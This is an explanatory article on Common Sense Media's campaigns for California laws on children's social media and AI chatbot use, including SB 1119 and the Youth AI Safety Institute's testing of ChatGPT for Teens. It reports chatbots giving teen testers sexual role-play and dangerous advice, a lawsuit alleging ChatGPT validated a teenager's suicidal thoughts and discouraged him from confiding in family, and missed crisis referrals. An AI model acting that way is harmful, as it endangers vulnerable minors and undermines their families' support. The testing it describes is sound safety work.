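Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, did more to change the debate that autumn when she gave Congress and the press thousands of internal documents and testified that the company knew its products were hurting teenagers. In one internal study, about a third of teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. The study relied on what girls believed about the cause, so it is limited evidence of harm, but it is better evidence that the company had been warned. Common Sense worked with Haugen on proposals for new laws, and Steyer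 calls the company, now Meta, "the poster child for irresponsible behavior, period".

### The Age-Appropriate Design Code

Common Sense next sponsored the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which was modelled on British rules. It covers online services that children under 18 are likely to use, even those meant for adults. Companies must give children high privacy settings by default. They must estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The Code also restricts how they use children's data and prohibits "dark patterns", designs that push children to give up data or act against their own interests. A company would have to write a report on how a product could harm children before launching it.

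NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, sued in December 2022, and the Code has been in court ever since. NetChoice calls it a "Speech Code" that makes websites determine users' ages and restrict what those users can reach. Techdirt's *The Copia Institute Tells The Ninth Circuit That The District Court Got* (2024) accuses states of trying to turn the internet into "a teenager-free zone". Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole Code in 2023. The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 2024 that the required reports were probably unconstitutional, because they made companies give the state their opinion on which content might harm children. It sent the rest back to Freeman, who blocked the whole Code again in March 2025.

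The Ninth Circuit reversed part of that order on 12 March 2026. NetChoice had challenged the law "on its face", asking the judge to block it for every company at once. To win, it had to work through the full range of cases the law covers and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the others. It had not done this for the definition of covered services or the age-estimation rule, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). But the court kept the block on the data-use restrictions and the ban on dark patterns, which it found too vague. The dark patterns rule covers designs that lead children to do things "materially detrimental" to their well-being, as K-12 Dive explained, and a company can't easily tell what that includes. Justice Alito had voted against the video game law for similar vagueness.

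Both sides claimed to have won. By NetChoice's count, five of the six substantive provisions it challenged remain blocked. Johnson, a Common Sense adviser who filed its brief in the case, wrote in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) that the court had twice lifted most of the order against the Code. Their accounts differ because NetChoice counts only the provisions it challenged individually, while many others had been on hold only because Freeman blocked the entire law.

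Those other provisions are now enforceable, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective*. Holland & Knight (2026) were more cautious, noting that California had agreed not to enforce the law during an earlier round of the case and might make the same agreement again if NetChoice renewed its challenge. Four years after the Code passed, it has therefore changed much less than its sponsors intended. Legislators have also learned from it which rules survive legal challenges best, and later laws are more specific about the features they prohibit.

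### Warning labels

On 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 56, which Common Sense sponsored with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. From 1 January 2027, social media platforms must show users under 18 a health warning, which they can dismiss, when they first open the service each day. After three hours of use in a day, a larger warning must fill most of the screen for at least 30 seconds, and it must return after each further hour. The warnings state that social media is associated with significant mental health harms and has not been proven safe for young users.

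Steyer compared the labels to those on cigarettes and alcohol in Common Sense Media's *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025). Vivek Murthy, a former surgeon general, and more than 40 state attorneys general had also called for warnings on social media. The comparison is imperfect because researchers had established that smoking causes lung cancer, while the Californian label claims only an association with harm. The label's more accurate wording may help in court, because a state can more easily make companies print plain facts than disputed opinions. Game companies had objected on similar grounds to the "18" label in the 2005 video game law.

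### AB 1709 and the limits on feeds

Common Sense also sponsored Assembly Bill 1709, which goes further than any of these laws. Josh Lowenthal, a Long Beach Democrat, carried the bill, and it passed both houses with no votes against. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, platforms may not give users under 16 "addictive features", including personalised feeds and videos that play automatically. They may offer accounts without those features, but must delete any other account belonging to a child under 16.

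Common Sense Media listed fines of up to $50,000 per affected child for a knowing violation and $25,000 for a negligent one. The attorney general and local prosecutors enforce the law, and the attorney general can add features to the list. Foster (2026) reported in *Asm. Josh Lowenthal on regulating social media use for children* that a separate Lowenthal law from the same week, Assembly Bill 2, makes technology companies financially liable when they cause harm. Steyer said AB 1709 "drew the line the industry spent a decade pretending didn't exist" and urged every other state to copy it.

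Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate federal suits on 4 November 2026 to block the law before it takes effect. Each relies on the First Amendment and Section 230. Meta argues that the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). Google mainly argues that the law overrides parents' choices. The companies have also learned from NetChoice's difficulties with the Design Code. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) notes that each company asks for relief only as the law applies to its own services, so none has to prove the law invalid for everyone.

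The free-speech claim depends on whether a personalised feed is a form of expression. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to allow, much as a newspaper editor does. But the justices did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to the user's past behaviour.

Judge Edward Davila took up that question on 5 August 2026, when the same companies tried to stop Senate Bill 976, an earlier Californian law that bars personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. He called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He reasoned that a platform shows someone cat videos because an algorithm predicts that they will watch, whether or not anyone at the company thinks cats are good. He distinguished this from removing posts about self-harm, which expresses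 a judgement about what is right. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he refused to block the law. He refused again later that month.

EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* presents the November suits as a repeat of the arguments that Davila rejected. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in that case, has an interest in reading the ruling broadly. The two laws' different treatment of parents could matter. A parent can consent to a personalised feed under SB 976, but the companies argue that AB 1709 replaces the parent's judgement with the state's, as KQED's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue to Block California Law* explained. Scalia had objected to the video game law partly because it restricted children whose parents did not mind. Davila's comparison to a mirror also fits real feeds imperfectly, since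 a company can rank posts by predicted interest and push down those it considers harmful in the same step. But if other judges accept that personalisation is not speech, California will not have to meet the strict test that defeated the video game law.

Other critics say the law is really a ban on social media for teenagers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued this while the bill was before the legislature. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called the law "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and described "addictive design" as a platitude that does not identify specific harms. The charge that the law is a ban is too broad, because the text allows accounts for under-16s, although the legislature's own findings describe a minimum age. How close the law comes to a ban depends on the service. A teenager could still follow friends on an app that shows posts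 in chronological order. TikTok, which is built around a personalised feed, says it would have to redesign its service for younger users.

To treat under-16s differently, a platform also has to check the ages of all its users, including adults. EFF has objected to age checks in the federal KIDS Act for this reason, arguing that people of all ages should be able to go online "without revealing sensitive data" (quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*). California has tried to address the problem with Assembly Bill 1043, which Common Sense supported and Newsom signed on the same day as the warning-label law. A parent enters the child's age when setting up a phone or computer, and the device then sends apps an age range, so they do not need a birth date or passport copy. AB 1709 relies on this system, which reveals much less than an identity check would but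 works only if whoever sets up the device enters the right age.

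## Common Sense Media's turn to AI, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Steyer wanted rules for AI to come sooner than they had for social media. "We can't make the same mistake we did with social media," he said in a statement from Common Sense Media (2026), adding that companies had "used our kids as guinea pigs".

The drawback of acting early is that legislators must write rules before researchers have tracked users for long. California's video game law failed partly because the state could not prove harm, and in 2022 there could be no long-term research on children who grow up with chatbots.

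### The first AI risk assessments

Common Sense started by reviewing AI products, much as it reviewed films and games, and published its first AI ratings in November 2023. It now calls these reviews AI risk assessments. Each one gives a product an overall risk level and a risk level for each of eight principles, such as keeping children safe, supporting human connection and using data responsibly.

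A chatbot is harder to review than a film because it can answer the same question differently each time, and its maker can change it at any time. Testers therefore hold many conversations with it, including some long ones and some that try to get around its safeguards. Their results apply only to the version they used.

Common Sense also worked with the industry, announcing a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024 to produce AI guidelines and educational materials for families and teachers. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* describes the same work but dates it to 2025.

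In April 2025 Common Sense published its assessment of companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a humanlike relationship with the user. It worked with Stanford's Brainstorm lab, which studies technology and mental health. Its testers posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, raised subjects such as sex and self-harm, and easily obtained sexual role-play and dangerous advice. Common Sense concluded that nobody under 18 should use these products.

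This method can show what a chatbot will do when a teenager pushes it, but not how often that happens in ordinary use. Common Sense says that nearly three in four teenagers have used a companion chatbot. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) puts the share at roughly half, with 11 per cent using one daily. The higher figure probably includes many teenagers who tried one and stopped.

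### AB 1064 and Newsom's veto

Common Sense sponsored Assembly Bill 1064 to turn its advice into law, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda, carried it. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm or violence and having sexually explicit conversations with a child.

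The standard in AB 1064 was unusually strict because it depended on what the product could foreseeably do, whereas many safety laws depend on whether the company took reasonable care. A developer can make harmful replies rare, but it can hardly show that a system that writes new text for every user will never produce one. The bill's definition of a companion chatbot was also broad. It came to include any system that could meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and the Assembly committee thought general products such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini could qualify. A strict reading might therefore have kept teenagers from using these products for homework.

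Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the conversations the bill targeted "abhorrent", but wrote that California could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". He promised to work on another bill in 2026.

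Steyer called the veto "deeply disappointing" and blamed "tremendous pressure from the Big Tech Lobby" in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The companies lobbied hard, but Newsom's stated objection also follows from the bill's wording. Newsom defied the industry on another matter the same day by signing AB 56, the social media warning-label law.

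Newsom also signed a milder chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 (Nguyễn, 2025, *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens*). Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, carried the bill. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must say that the chatbot is AI and remind the child to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

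### Rival initiatives and a merger

Steyer next tried to bypass the governor with a ballot initiative. In California, a proposed law goes to a statewide vote if its backers gather enough signatures, and the governor cannot veto the result. That autumn Common Sense proposed the California Kids AI Safety Act, which would have banned smartphones in schools, barred minors from chatbots capable of erotic conversation and let families sue.

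OpenAI answered in December with an initiative that largely repeated SB 243. According to CalMatters, both measures provided that the one with more "yes" votes would prevail. Voters who liked the idea of protecting children might have approved both, and OpenAI could then have defeated the stricter measure by winning more votes. Critics called the move manipulative.

On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Companies would have to estimate users' ages and give minors protective settings. Chatbots could not simulate romance with children, claim to be sentient or encourage them to withdraw from family and friends. Independent auditors would examine the products and report to the attorney general. Common Sense gave up the school phone ban, the rule on erotic chatbots and the private right of action, so only the state could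 enforce the measure.

Steyer said that competing measures would confuse voters. He also told KQED, in *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, that he would use whatever combination of strategies got rules passed. He would have preferred that the legislature pass a law, which would have saved the cost of a campaign. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, valued Common Sense's credibility with parents and legislators. OpenAI needed that credibility because plaintiffs in several lawsuits claimed that ChatGPT had driven users to delusions or suicide.

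### Objections from other advocates

The merger surprised groups that had campaigned for AB 1064 alongside Common Sense. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California sent legislators a letter against it. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported three main complaints:

- Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, without the groups and legislators who had worked on the earlier bill.
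- The measure covered only "severe harms", defined so narrowly that emotional distress from a chatbot might not count.
- It could exempt AI companies from consumer protections that California already had.

John Bennett, CITED's director, also questioned the tactics. He said advocates usually start with a very strong proposal and use it as leverage in the legislature. Steyer had given up several of his strongest demands before voters or legislators considered them. Common Sense did not answer the objections directly but said the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country.

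Padilla welcomed the agreement but objected that the initiative would amend the state constitution, making its rules hard to update as chatbots changed. This was a serious flaw in a measure that Steyer justified by the need to act early, because early rules are especially likely to need correction. A constitutional amendment also needed more signatures, 874,641 according to CalMatters' corrected figure. LAist reported 546,651, which is the threshold for an ordinary law.

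Common Sense and OpenAI halted the initiative before it reached the ballot, and the argument moved to the legislature.

### Adam's Law

Legislators took up the merged proposal in two parallel bills. Buffy Wicks, a former Common Sense employee, wrote Assembly Bill 2023 with Bauer-Kahan, and Padilla carried Senate Bill 1119. AB 2023 had reached the Senate by June, but SB 1119 became law. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* names all three legislators as the bill's authors. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026 in a package of 13 bills on children's online safety, which also included the social media law AB 1709.

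SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 in 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

The Assembly committee said both bills built on the framework in Common Sense's initiative, though Common Sense was not the formal sponsor. The advocates who had objected in January made progress in the legislature. CITED supported SB 1119, whose definition of harm includes severe psychological or emotional harm. Children Now, the group Steyer founded in 1988, also supported the bill but urged legislators to strengthen it.

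The law's main requirements begin on 1 July 2027. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day for minors. It also turns off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some flexibility on memory for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing fourteen things, including expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child excessively and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

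If a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies would have to alert parents, but the law's text allows them to offer the crisis line instead.

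| Measure | Limits for minors | Audits | Enforcement | Private right of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | No companion chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | None in the final bill | Attorney general and private lawsuits | Yes |
| Common Sense's original initiative, 2025 | No chatbot capable of erotic conversation | Not described by CalMatters or Axios | Included private lawsuits | Yes |
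| Merged initiative, 2026 | Protective settings; no simulated romance or emotional manipulation | Independent, with reports to the attorney general | Attorney general | No |
| SB 1119, enacted in 2026 | Time limits; reasonable measures against fourteen behaviours | Independent and confidential | Public prosecutors and private lawsuits | Yes, for a child who suffers actual harm |

The biggest change from AB 1064 is that the law judges a company by what it did to prevent harmful chatbot behavior, rather than by what its chatbot could do. A company that took sensible precautions can defend itself even if its chatbot gave a terrible answer. That made the law acceptable to OpenAI, which praised it for combining protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". But the legislature also restored families' right to sue, which Steyer had given up in his January agreement with OpenAI, so the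 law has stronger enforcement than that agreement.

Legislators also weakened the bill. CalMatters' record of its drafts shows that one version required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Earlier versions would have sent every audit to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report. Under the final law, the attorney general can obtain an audit only for cause and must keep it confidential. The law gives parents a company's own summary of its safety policy, but not independent test results.

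In the spring the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, warned that Common Sense would have "an outsized influence" if Steyer's brother Tom won the governor's race. Tom Steyer held no state office when Newsom signed Adam's Law.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test AI products, study their effects on children and set safety standards. Its executive director is Tom Siegel, who previously worked on trust and safety at Google. The institute took over the AI risk assessments and plans to turn some of them into repeatable automated tests.

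Other advocates objected to the institute's funding even before its launch. Politico had reported that Common Sense was asking OpenAI and other companies to help pay for it, and critics told CalMatters that the industry might end up auditing itself. Jamie Court of Consumer Watchdog said the prospect "bothers" him, though he did not begrudge Steyer the decision.

The institute acknowledges it takes money from industry, "including the makers of some of the technologies we evaluate". It says it has complete editorial independence and sole responsibility for its standards and results. OpenAI is one of Common Sense's funders, but ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) does not say how much of that funding supports the institute.

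CNN's report on the launch used the phrase "independent crash testing". Car insurers pay for the best-known private crash tests in the United States, and they save money when cars are safer. An AI company that pays for tests of its own chatbot benefits from a good rating whether or not the chatbot is safe. Editorial rules can reduce that conflict, but the institute could reassure outsiders more by publishing each company's contribution and its conditions.

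Its published ratings do not appear to favour the industry. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, in 2026 Common Sense and then the institute rated xAI's Grok and the AI features in Google Search an "Unacceptable Risk" and Anthropic's Claude a moderate risk. In October the institute also gave a harsh rating to OpenAI, a known funder, which is better evidence of independence.

### The ChatGPT for Teens rating

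OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. This set of safeguards and study features turns on for accounts that appear to belong to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI promised alerts to parents about dangerous conversations, help with learning instead of ready-made answers, and a chatbot that behaves less like a friend.

The institute had tested ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. Child psychiatrists and a paediatrician reviewed the responses, according to KQED's *Keep Teens Off ChatGPT, Says Youth AI Safety Institute* (2026). On 7 October, in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

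ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. But it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where the reviewers thought it should have. It fell below the institute's 95 per cent pass mark on three of the five most serious harms.

Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, in some cases for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Testers did trigger alerts on accounts with weeks of such conversations. Accounts registered as adult never switched to the teenage version, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13.

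Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense's AI programmes, told Harrison Dupré that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026). The institute worried that parents would trust safeguards that often failed.

Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that OpenAI disputed the results point by point. OpenAI said that much of the testing of alerts took place before the parent's and teenager's accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Its system can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age, with some extra protections in the meantime. OpenAI also said its own data showed that under-18s were seeing more crisis hotline information than before.

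OpenAI's explanation about linking also fits the institute's results. The institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history because only older accounts produced them, but those accounts had also had time to finish linking. It could find out which explanation is right by linking new accounts, waiting a day or two and repeating the test. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who has just set up the controls could wrongly assume that they are working.

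OpenAI's answer on referrals is weaker. A referral appears in the teenager's own conversation, so the delay in linking accounts does not explain why ChatGPT missed so many. ChatGPT could also show more hotline messages overall and still miss a quarter of the cases that need one. But the institute's figure depends on its reviewers' judgement of when a referral was warranted and on prompts its testers wrote. It shows a serious gap in the safeguards, but it is not an estimate of how many real teenagers in crisis went without help.

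### Steyer's position on AI

Steyer wants binding rules for children's use of AI while the products are still new, and he is willing to negotiate those rules with the companies. He argues that regulation serves the industry's long-term interests because the industry depends on public trust. In January Common Sense still said that companion chatbots "are not safe for anyone under 18". But the initiative Steyer announced that day would have let minors use chatbots with restrictions, as Adam's Law does. He has accepted regulated access because it is the rule he can get passed.

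Comparing AI with social media remains central to Steyer's campaign. *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI* (Luscombe, 2026) covers a summit that Common Sense organised in October, where Chelsea Clinton and the former surgeon general Vivek Murthy discussed what AI means for the next generation.

In these campaigns, Steyer has focused on harm to children, teenagers and their families. He has mentioned that the public needs to trust "the big frontier labs", but has not based his case on wider dangers such as a catastrophic loss of control over AI. A separate initiative proposed for the same 2026 ballot did address catastrophic risk. It would have let a state commission slow or stop the development of AI models, a power that none of Common Sense's chatbot proposals included.
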